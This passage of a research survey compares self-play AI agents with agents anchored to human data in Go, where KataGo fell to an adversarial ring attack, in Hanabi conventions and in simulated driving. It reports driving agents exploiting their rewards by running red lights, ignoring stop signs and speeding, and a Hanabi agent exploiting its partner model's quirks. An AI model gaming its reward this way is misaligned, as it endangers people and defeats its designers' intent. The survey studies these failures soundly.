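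According to the same documentation, KataGo's public training run, which produced the network that Wang and colleagues beat, also used outside data. So human positions didn't prevent the ring attack, at least in the amounts that KataGo used. Rings are very uncommon in normal play between people, so a random sample of human games would have contained few of them, and fewer still in which the ring was in danger.

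The positions that did help came from the adversary's own games. After the attack became public, Go players online also found new kinds of ring, and the developers added those. Human data was useful here because people were deliberately looking for KataGo's mistakes, whereas ordinary game records show what people usually do.

Anchoring to human play discourages unusual moves, whether or not they are good, so it would address a different problem. In the ring games, KataGo misjudged which stones were safe, and its individual moves could look quite normal. Anchoring those moves to a human model would have helped only if the model knew how to defend a ring. A model trained on ordinary games might not, because it too would have seen few rings. Tseng and colleagues write that ResTNet and a similar project trained by imitation on games played by people and by convolutional programs, though they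 don't say how much of each. If ResTNet's data included human games, they weren't enough to remove the weakness.

Human habits could still protect a program by accident. Wang and colleagues' adversary did worse against a much earlier version of KataGo than against the strongest version. Their Go expert thought that the weaker network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the ring. An anchor might preserve such caution, but it would also preserve the wasted moves, which better players learn to stop making.

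Choosing where self-play games start is a more direct way to improve coverage. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo trained on a famously difficult problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. About 70% of its self-play games started somewhere in the problem. About a sixth of those started from the initial position, and the rest from positions in earlier human solutions and in lines that KataGo had favored. The developers chose this method partly so that KataGo could analyze the human solutions. They also doubted that a program could learn the problem unaided, since they already knew that Go programs were weak in large fights and unusual shapes.

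Variety could also come from sources other than human data. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using the method behind the 2022 Stratego agent. These methods might find attacks like the ring without human help, but neither group tested them.

### People have weaknesses too

People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, but nobody has tested them as harshly as KataGo was tested. Its attacker could consult a copy of its network at will and play against it for hundreds of millions of training steps, while KataGo learned nothing. A policy trained for that long against a frozen copy of a human champion would surely find weaknesses too. Strong programs already beat human professionals in almost every game, so they don't need a special attack to win.

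KataGo has a weakness that much weaker players don't share. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if nobody of ordinary skill could consistently rescue it by taking over at the decisive moment, without hindsight. None of the Go programs they tested meets that standard, because an amateur could take over and save the ring of stones. By contrast, an amateur usually couldn't rescue a professional from a loss to KataGo.

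People also adapt during a match. Someone who had lost a large ring would probably watch for the same trick in the next game, while the bot on KGS kept losing to it. The comparison is partly unfair, because the bot's weights were fixed and a program could be allowed to keep learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the program while an attacker is still probing it, but they haven't built one.

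## Whether Hanabi agents need human data to cooperate with people

KataGo lost to opponents whose style its training had never produced. In a cooperative game, an unfamiliar partner can unintentionally cause similar trouble. Researchers study this problem mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own.

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colors, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in every color. The team builds one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for each card played correctly, up to 25. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and recovers one for each discard. It loses one of its three lives when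 a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, and the game ends when it loses the third. Some researchers then score the game as zero and others let the team keep its points, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so good players use conventions to give them extra meaning. If two partners hint a color only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play it."

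### Codes that only one pair understands

Agents that train by self-play invent conventions too. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from a separate training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Nothing about the color suggests either meaning. If a code gives each of the five colors a different instruction, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways to assign them, and all earn the same reward. Two agents that settled on assignments independently would agree on one of the five colors on average. This is the same argument from many equilibria, applied to a game where nearly every move is also a message.

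Self-play scores can't reveal whether agents depend on private conventions, because both players share them. Cross-play can, because it pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues trained 12 self-play agents with four slightly different network designs, and the average score fell from 23.97 points in self-play to 2.52 in cross-play. The self-play agent they chose for their test with people averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, but they had picked it because it did well in cross-play.

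Hu and colleagues used cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately with the same method, as an easier substitute for testing with people. They reasoned that agents that can't cooperate with each other in this test are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else. But good cross-play scores don't show that agents can cooperate with people, because agents from a method that always arrived at the same strange code would score perfectly and still confuse a human partner.

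Agents from separate training runs of the same program might also cooperate more easily than agents built by different teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this in Yokai, another cooperative game. They trained agents with Hu and colleagues' method and varied details of the program, such as the learning-rate schedule and the initialization of the weights. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the usual test did not noticeably overstate cooperation here. But one team wrote all the versions, and the result covers only one game and one method.

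### Training with shuffled colors

Methods for zero-shot coordination aim to produce agents that cooperate with strangers at the first meeting, with no data about them. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, removes any signaling convention that depends on arbitrary labels.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" explains its idea with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they win only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because it pays more. But a stranger who also wants a full point will probably choose a different one, so the expected payoff is 1/9, about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both players can single out without talking.

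Swapping the colors in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player before every training game. When one agent hints what it sees as blue, its partner may see green. A code in which blue means "discard your first card" therefore fails most of the time, and the agents stop using it. They can still use a rule such as "play the card I just pointed to", because it doesn't depend on which color was named.

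| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, safe to discard, or neither. It encouraged the agents to act on what they knew about their cards. It helped cross-play more than Other-Play did, and combining the two worked best.

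Shuffling the colors doesn't stop agents from developing codes that treat all colors alike. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card." Other-Play also needs the designer to list the game's symmetries, which is easy for five colors but much harder for most real tasks.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games in which the team lost all three lives. Those losses happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

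Cross-play scores ranked the two agents correctly but overestimated how well both would do with human partners. An agent that averages about 21 or 22 points with agents trained the same way can still score far lower with people.

### Taking hints literally

Off-belief learning, a later method by many of the same researchers, is stricter about what an agent may infer. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to choose its best action while assuming that

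- everyone's past actions came from a fixed policy, which at the start is random play;
- everyone's future actions will come from the policy now being trained.

Suppose you hold a green card that has a 30% chance of being playable, judging from the cards you can see. A partner who hints at random is equally likely to point it out whether or not it is playable, so you learn only that the card is green, and the chance stays at 30%. The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

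The result is a level-1 agent, which has no conventions. Its policy can then become the fixed policy for level 2. If a level-1 partner points out green cards 60% of the time when they are playable and 20% of the time when they aren't, then a hint that your card is green raises the chance that it's playable from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. Level 2 can use that inference, and later levels can build on it.

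Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution. At the last turn of the game, the fixed policy determines what an agent believes about the hidden cards, which determines the value of each action and therefore the agent's choice. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier turn, back to the start. The argument fails in ordinary self-play because beliefs depend on the policy the agents are still learning, so the beliefs and the policy can change to fit each other.

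Independent runs should produce compatible agents, apart from training errors. The level-1 agents averaged 20.92 in self-play, which shows how well a team can do without conventions. Higher-level agents scored better and also cooperated better with a network that imitated people. The test of human compatibility used this network instead of human players.

### Overcooked and the partners people prefer

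In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to avoid getting in each other's way. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues showed that self-play agents play it badly with people. To address this, they trained a behavioral clone on human data and then trained an agent as a best response to the clone. BRBot, a Diplomacy agent, was later trained the same way.

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021, a method that needs no human data. It trains many self-play agents, saves copies of each at several points in training, and then trains one more agent to cooperate with all of the copies. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners. They reported that in Overcooked this agent scored higher with people than an agent trained to partner with a model that imitates human play, and that people preferred it.

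People want more from a partner than points. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reviews earlier Hanabi studies, including one from 2021 in which Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although the scores were similar. In another study, by Liang and colleagues, 41% of participants took an agent for a person when its hints implied more than they literally said, compared with 24% for an agent that chose hints by how much information they carried.

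### Training on human games

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a Hanabi agent using about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, in which the average score was 15.88. A model trained to imitate these players averaged 19.72 when playing with itself, partly because it always chose its most likely move and so avoided some human lapses.

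An agent trained as a best response to this clone scored 23.19 when playing with it. The researchers thought this score was suspiciously high for such a weak partner and that the agent had probably learned to exploit the clone's quirks. Their own method keeps a human anchor in place for longer.

1. Use piKL, the anchored search first built for Diplomacy, to generate better games than the clone's own. Each player draws a λ centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10. Then train an imitator on these games that can play at each level of λ. It scores between 21.81 and 22.66 with itself.
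2. Train a best response to this imitator, with a weak pull toward the clone (λ = 0.1).
3. During real games, search ahead from each position, but stay close to the agent from step 2 (λ = 2) unless another move looks much better. This is meant to prevent disasters when a person does something unfamiliar.

Rewards are points in Hanabi, so an action that people choose a tenth as often as another has to gain 2.3 × λ more points to be worth choosing. That is 23 points at λ = 10, nearly a perfect score, and 0.23 points at λ = 0.1. The first step uses strong anchors because it models people, and the second uses a weak one mainly to break ties.

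The researchers tested the result with 56 people. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the best response to the plain clone, and one with the new agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. A lost game counted as zero.

| Tester's own rating | Testers | With a human expert | With a best response to the clone | With the anchored agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
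| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents did better with beginners and intermediate players than the human experts did, even though each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts did much better than the agents only when paired with other experts, who follow the same published conventions. The overall lead over the human experts is 2.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5, so the lead isn't conclusive. Two newcomers are too few to show anything, and the two agents' results were too close to tell which was better.

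A second trial, in which only experts took part, came closer to showing a difference between the agents. The experts played repeatedly with both agents and knew which one they had. The anchored agent averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, and the best response to the clone averaged 21.21 over 111. The anchored agent reached a perfect score in 32% of its games, compared with 23% for the best response. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058).

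Both agents in these trials learned from human games, so the trials provide little evidence about whether human data was necessary. Hu and colleagues left out agents trained without human data. They noted that such agents scored about 16 with a similar clone, compared with about 23 for their own.

### When human data is scarce

Few tasks have 240,000 recorded games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a public test of what developers can do with less. They collected 147,621 games from another website, hanab.live, where players follow a shared set of written conventions, but released only 3,079 of them. They used the full collection to train "human proxies". These start as clones of the players and then improve through self-play, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to the original clones. Developers can't download the proxies,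 and each submitted agent gets one run of 1,000 games with them.

The penalty fixed the clones' worst weakness, which was how often they scored zero. The three-player clones did so in 66% and 76% of their games with each other, compared with less than 1% for the finished proxies. The proxies still predicted human moves nearly as well as the clones did.

#### The strength of the penalty

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained eight two-player agents from the same clone, changing only the weight on the penalty. In this study the weight is between 0 and 1, and raising it lowers the weight on the reward. The clone scored 19.53 with itself and predicted 67.4% of human moves. Each trained agent played 5,000 games with itself.

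| Penalty weight | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The agents with anchoring weights of 0 and 0.01 played better with themselves than the clone did with itself, but they played badly with the clone. As in Diplomacy, starting from network weights trained on human data did not keep the agents compatible with people. The agent with an anchoring weight of 0.70 stayed compatible but kept more of the clone's blunders.

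The anchor also made the agents stronger in self-play, up to a point. The average score peaked at 23.42 with a weight of 0.13, and the agents played the most perfect games at a weight of 0.20. One plausible reason is that learning good conventions from scratch takes a great deal of practice, and the anchor preserved conventions that already worked. Other self-play methods reach about 24 without any human data, so this result doesn't show that human conventions are the best possible.

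#### The ranking

The table gives average scores with the human proxies. Every method that used human data used the small public set, except the one in the top row, which the researchers included as a reference point.

| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
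| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | Public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | Written description | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Clone alone | Public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a general language model with no special training in Hanabi, and it played only 100 games. In the two-player game, telling it the conventions raised its score from 5.43 to 9.91.

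When only a small amount of human data was available, the best agent used none of it, but with the full collection, the best response to a clone of human play did better. The learning method matters as much as the data. An agent anchored to the small-data clone did poorly in the two-player game, probably because that clone was so weak. Fictitious Co-Play, which had worked well in Overcooked, also did badly. Its 36 self-play agents would each have had their own signaling conventions, and there is no reason to expect that any of these resembled the human ones.

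All of these scores come from play with proxies rather than people, which favors some methods. The proxies were developed from clones trained on the full collection of games, so an agent trained to partner a clone of the same games has in effect practiced with a similar player. The proxies also rarely blunder, which may be why off-belief learning scored 21 with them, while Hu and colleagues reported about 16 for data-free agents paired with a clone of more casual players. None of these studies had people play with both an off-belief agent and an agent trained on human games, the comparison that would settle the question for Hanabi.

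### Where human and machine conventions differ

Scores can show that two partners have different conventions, but not what those conventions are. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari measure conventions more directly by calculating, for each card played, the exact chance that it fails given only the visible cards and the literal content of past hints. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to the numbers 2 to 5. If eight unseen cards fit that description and three are playable, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. If players who take such risks fail much less often, they must have learned more from the hints than the literal content.

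The researchers call the difference between the predicted and actual failure rates of plays the convention gap. In games between people on hanab.live, the predicted rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. For pairs of simple rule-based programs, the gap was about zero, mostly because they played a card only when the information they had guaranteed it was safe.

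When people played with a program, the gap depended on how the program chose its hints. In games from an older experiment with three rule-based partners, the gap was 20 and 24 points with the two programs that chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do. It was 6 points with the third, which just gave informative hints, and people's plays with that program failed 34% of the time. People also sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 22% of the time with human partners, against a predicted 69%, but 84% of the time with the programs, against a predicted 72%. This is what one would expect if people were inferring messages that the programs hadn't sent.

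Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, applied the same measure to five levels of off-belief agents. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Most of the rise came from the rule that a player should play a card if their partner has just hinted its color. At level 5, such plays had a 41% literal chance of failing but failed 0.8% of the time. People follow the rule about as reliably, with a gap of 40.9 points compared with 40.3 for the agents. The agents learned this human convention without seeing any human games, much as AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences.

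The level-5 agents did not learn the finesse, a convention that hanab.live players teach one another, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. Right after a color hint about one card, people sometimes play another card that no hint has touched. Based only on the literal content of the hints, those plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The level-5 agents rarely tried such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to express this kind of hint, because its first level assumes that a hint about one card gives no information about the others.

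They also found that clones of human players keep the common conventions but lose the ones that only people use. An anchor can preserve only what the clone has learned, so even a strong anchor might not teach an agent the finesse.

### Discoveries and arbitrary choices

Conventions add about three points to a Hanabi pair's score. Level-1 agents score 20.92 without conventions, and self-play agents score about 24 with them. The comparison is rough because the agents also differ in other ways.

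The arbitrary conventions that Hanabi agents develop in self-play add almost nothing to their scores. Using blue to mean "discard your first card", for example, works no better than using another color, and it fails with a partner who chose differently. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play banned codes that depend on particular colors, and the self-play score fell by 0.03 to 0.04 points, about the size of the measurement error. Agents trained with level-5 off-belief learning average about 24.1 points with conventions that any independent run should reproduce.

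Fukushima and Puphal measured how much the conventions matter by blocking them in level-5 agents. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a color hint, their average score fell by 2.0 points. They mostly waited a turn and then played the card. When they could never play a card known only by its color, the score fell by 5.8 points. These figures probably overstate the conventions' value, since the agents had no chance to retrain.

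In the lever game, two players score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Other-Play chooses the tenth because the rules don't indicate which of the nine a stranger will choose. A single observation of what people do would be enough to earn the full point. The best argument for human data in Hanabi is that people have already agreed on some arbitrary but useful choices like this, and an agent can't work out which ones from the rules.

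A convention that people don't use could also be an improvement worth adopting. Hanabi leaves little room to test this. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a search method that averages 24.61 in self-play, and not every deck allows a perfect score. Their best anchored agent scored 23.42, about a point lower, so anchoring loses few points in this game.

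## How much human data a driving agent needs

Driving has a simple goal, to arrive without hitting anything, and a simulator can supply almost unlimited practice. But drivers also share habits about speed, distance and giving way that a reward for arriving doesn't cover. This makes driving a good test of how weakly an agent can be anchored to human behavior, and whether it needs anchoring at all.

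### GIGAFLOW's hand-written rules

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recorded human driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one network controls all the road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

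The reward has nine terms. Agents gain reward for reaching their goals, keeping to their lanes and moving forward, and lose it for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and taking time. Each agent gets its own random weights on these terms, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent can't see the others' weights, so it has to learn to be careful around every other agent. The researchers also occasionally blind up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and force up to 10% to brake sharply at random moments.

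All of the policy's results come from simulation. It beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax), even though each of those systems was built or trained for its particular benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided five of them. When they set every agent to prioritize safety, an agent drove about 3 million kilometers between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but the simulated agents shared the road only with copies of themselves.

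GIGAFLOW's policy also scored 0.62 for realism in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. Several models trained to imitate people scored lower.

Human knowledge still entered training through the maps and the reward. GIGAFLOW's agents didn't have to work out which side of the road to use, because the map marks each lane's direction and the reward encourages them to follow it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to anticipate exploits. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, so an agent can gain by running a long red light. The researchers kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less, and found that the agents still waited at longer ones.

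*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies for the Estonian city of Tartu, trained without human driving data. They build on GIGAFLOW's ideas but did not match its performance. The agents exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The researchers list both the reward and the scale of training among the remaining challenges, so the reward may not be the only cause of these problems.

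### Two earlier anchors for driving

An anchor can replace most of the hand-written reward terms. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded agents only for reaching a destination, which earned 1 point. An agent that crashed or left the road was removed from the simulation. They trained a behavioral clone on 30 minutes of human driving to serve as the anchor, then ran self-play with a KL(anchor, policy) penalty. They call the method human-regularized PPO because it extends PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

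When driving among copies of themselves in the training scenes, agents reached their goals about 93% of the time with or without the anchor. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving in 10,000 new scenes, the anchored agents collided in 14.7% of cases and the unanchored ones in 27.3%. The clone alone reached its goal 44% of the time. At one setting of the anchor's strength, agents stayed 60% closer to the human drivers' recorded positions and reached about 1% fewer goals.

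*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model that predicts the movements of everyone in a traffic scene. Training penalized each agent for departing from these predictions, this time with KL(policy, anchor). The anchor had access to the whole scene, while each agent observed only its surroundings. The resulting policy had about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the leading imitation model, and simulated traffic about ten times as fast. Its realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for that imitation model.

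The anchor didn't have to be very realistic itself, since one with a realism score of only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues also found that rewarding agents for reaching a goal makes them speed up unnaturally, and that the anchor let them drop this reward without losing realism. In that setup, the anchor got the agents to move as well as making them drive like humans.

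### From ten minutes to thirty hours

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data an anchor needs. They call their method "spiced" self-play.

1. Take recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. Use only the path of the recording car, which had an expert human driver at the wheel.
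2. Work out what the driver did in each tenth of a second, as a movement forward, a movement sideways and a change of direction.
3. Train a behavioral clone on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of this driving, then freeze it.
4. Train a new policy by self-play, starting from random weights, for 20 billion steps (about 63 years of driving). It earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A KL(anchor, policy) penalty, with λ fixed at 0.075 throughout training, holds it near the clone.

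Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then had each policy drive one car in 10,000 new scenes while all other traffic followed its recorded paths. A collision counts as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving toward it. The comparison model, SMART, learned by imitation from the full dataset.

| Training | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
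|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, anchored | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, anchored | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, anchored | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play, anchored | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and increasing the data to 30 hours made no clear further difference. The margins of error are 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on most of these rates, and the listed training settings include only one random seed, so the order of the three larger anchors is weak evidence that one is better than another.

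With 30 minutes of data, total collisions fell less than at-fault ones, from 2.7% to 2.0% of scenes, because collisions that didn't count as the anchored car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. With 10 minutes, these rose to 2.5%, so total collisions went up even though at-fault ones went down. One plausible reason is that the replayed cars never brake for the anchored car, so they hit it more often when it is slower and more hesitant. The 10-minute policy completed 94.1% of trips without an accident, compared with 96.7% for the unanchored policy. Every anchored policy left the road more often than the unanchored one.

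Collisions also became milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the unanchored policy's collisions and 2.0% of the anchored policy's. These percentages don't match the 213 and 62 at-fault collisions listed beside them. They would fit 20 collisions out of 86 and 1 out of 51, so they may describe only a subset. Severe collisions clearly became rarer, but how much rarer is less certain.

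### Why so little is enough

The agent learns to drive from the reward and needs the anchor only to learn which of many workable styles people use. The same was true of Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers, which needed only 20 recorded actions. Driving conventions on real roads are more complicated than choosing a side, but 30 minutes of driving at ten decisions a second still provides 18,000 examples.

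The policies also drove far better than their anchors. In the replayed scenes, the clone trained on 30 minutes of data completed 37% of its trips without an accident, and the policy anchored to it completed 97%. Even the clone trained on 30 hours of data completed only 67%.

For example, a clone that makes a serious steering error in 1% of its decisions has about a 60% chance of making at least one during a nine-second drive of 90 decisions. A policy that makes the error a hundredth as often and otherwise copies the clone is only about 0.04 nats away from it at each decision, so fixing the error earns a large reward for a small penalty. Cornelisse and Vinitsky saw the same effect in 2024. Replaying the human actions in their data, which they had inferred imperfectly from the recordings, took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, but policies anchored to a clone of those actions went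 off the road only 2% to 4% of the time.

It isn't clear whether the direction of the KL penalty matters here. Both of Cornelisse's studies used KL(anchor, policy) and SPACeR used KL(policy, anchor), but the anchors, rewards and simulators differed too. Nobody has compared the two directions in driving while holding everything else fixed.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human data. The self-play scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings, about 125 hours of real traffic. This data is much easier to use than recorded driving actions, but the amount matters. With only 10 recorded scenes to practice in, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14% of tests, compared with 0.7% with 50,000 scenes. The unanchored policy practiced in the same scenes, so they don't explain the anchor's benefit. But the researchers' claim of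 using 2,500 times less data than imitation counts only the recorded driving actions.

The anchor also helps less when agents train for longer. In 2024 the agents trained for 140 million steps, and the unanchored ones collided in 27.3% of replayed tests. In 2026 they trained for 20 billion steps, and the unanchored ones collided in 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the simulators and tests differ, but the anchor's benefit fell from about 13 percentage points to less than one.

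### Whether fast driving is a skill

Trips took about two thirds longer with the anchor, averaging 64 steps (6.4 seconds) compared with 38 for the unanchored policy. The unanchored cars drove very fast, swerved around the replayed traffic and squeezed through narrow gaps. The anchored cars kept a greater distance, avoided cutting in and gave way at intersections.

But the reward does not directly favor speed. The speed comes from discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. In this study, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, so the point for arriving is worth 0.99³⁸, or about 0.68, after 38 steps and about 0.53 after 64. Suppose a crash subtracts 1 point at the moment the car would have arrived, and the car gets no point for arriving. Saving those 26 steps is then worth an added crash risk of up to about 11%. No passenger would accept that, so at least part of the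 speed comes from a flaw in the reward.

GIGAFLOW's designers corrected the same flaw by hand. Besides shortening the red lights, they penalized harsh acceleration and stopped penalizing stationary agents for elapsed time. Anchoring agents to human behavior has a similar effect without anyone having to list the problems.

Some of the speed lost to anchoring could come from real skill. A computer may react faster than a person, so it could safely leave a smaller gap. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that self-play agents may learn to drive closer together than people find comfortable, because each one is driving among copies of itself. That could be a better convention than the human one on a road reserved for such cars, but on a shared road the people in the other cars would bear part of the risk.

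Even when one policy controlled every car, the faster, unanchored policy had collisions 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the policy anchored to 30 minutes of human data. A fairer test of the anchor's drawbacks would compare it with self-play under a reward that sensibly weighs time, risk and other people's comfort, but none of these studies did this.

### Realism and safety

Anchoring to 30 minutes of human data raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. More data didn't raise it further, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone is the limit. The imitation model scored higher, at 0.755, but caused at least twice as many collisions as each policy anchored to 30 minutes of data or more. Self-play without human driving data scored 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 in three different studies, so scores aren't comparable across studies.

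The realism score measures resemblance to a recording, which isn't the same as good driving. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot. Their agent legally continued straight and stayed on the road, but received a low score for its use of the map. When sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to leave the road, agents that leave it too score higher.

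### What replayed traffic can't test

Replayed cars follow their recordings whatever the agent does, which probably favors the anchored policies. A human drove the agent's car in the recording, so an agent that keeps to that driver's pace finds the same gaps in traffic. An agent that arrives early may end up in the path of a car whose real driver would have slowed down for it.

A second test used rule-based cars that keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers ran it on 200 especially difficult scenes, those in which the car's path crossed the most other paths.

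| Policy | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchored, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchored, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchored, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 2.7% | Not tested |

The anchor helped less against traffic that could react, and the 3-hour policy's advantage there was within the margin of error. The policies also no longer had fewer at-fault collisions than imitation, although they still completed far more trips without an accident. The researchers think that difficult encounters are too rare in the short training scenes, and suggest training on them more often or sometimes using the human clone as a partner.

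Training directly against the replays produces a different weakness, because the agents learn to drive among cars that never respond. They caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed tests, a lower rate than any policy in the first table, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests when they drove among copies of themselves.

None of the studies described here tested these policies among people on a real road, and researchers disagree about whether to keep the human anchor. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes another system trained without demonstrations, argues that human regularization ties agents to recorded driving when self-play could explore beyond it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports strong benchmark results for a camera-based policy trained without human trajectories, but its researchers still expect the most capable real-world policies to combine self-play with human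 data, possibly through a KL penalty.

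## How much novelty an anchor costs in games

*TerraZero* objects that anchoring ties driving agents to what people already do. This objection is easier to test in games, where the result shows who played better and large databases show what people would have played.

A novel move here is one that people in the same situation rarely choose and that proves strong. Its rarity can be measured by the probability that a model trained on human games gives it. Its strength has to be judged from results or by a player much stronger than the people in the records. A Hanabi code in which blue means "discard your first card" is rare among people but doesn't count as novel, because any other color would work as well. The loss from an anchor is the strength an agent gives up because it no longer finds or plays novel moves. Measuring that loss properly requires two agents that differ only in the anchor.

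Whether a move is novel also depends on when the human games used for comparison were played. Once people copy a move, a model trained on newer games gives it a higher probability, and an anchor built from that model no longer discourages it.

### Move 37

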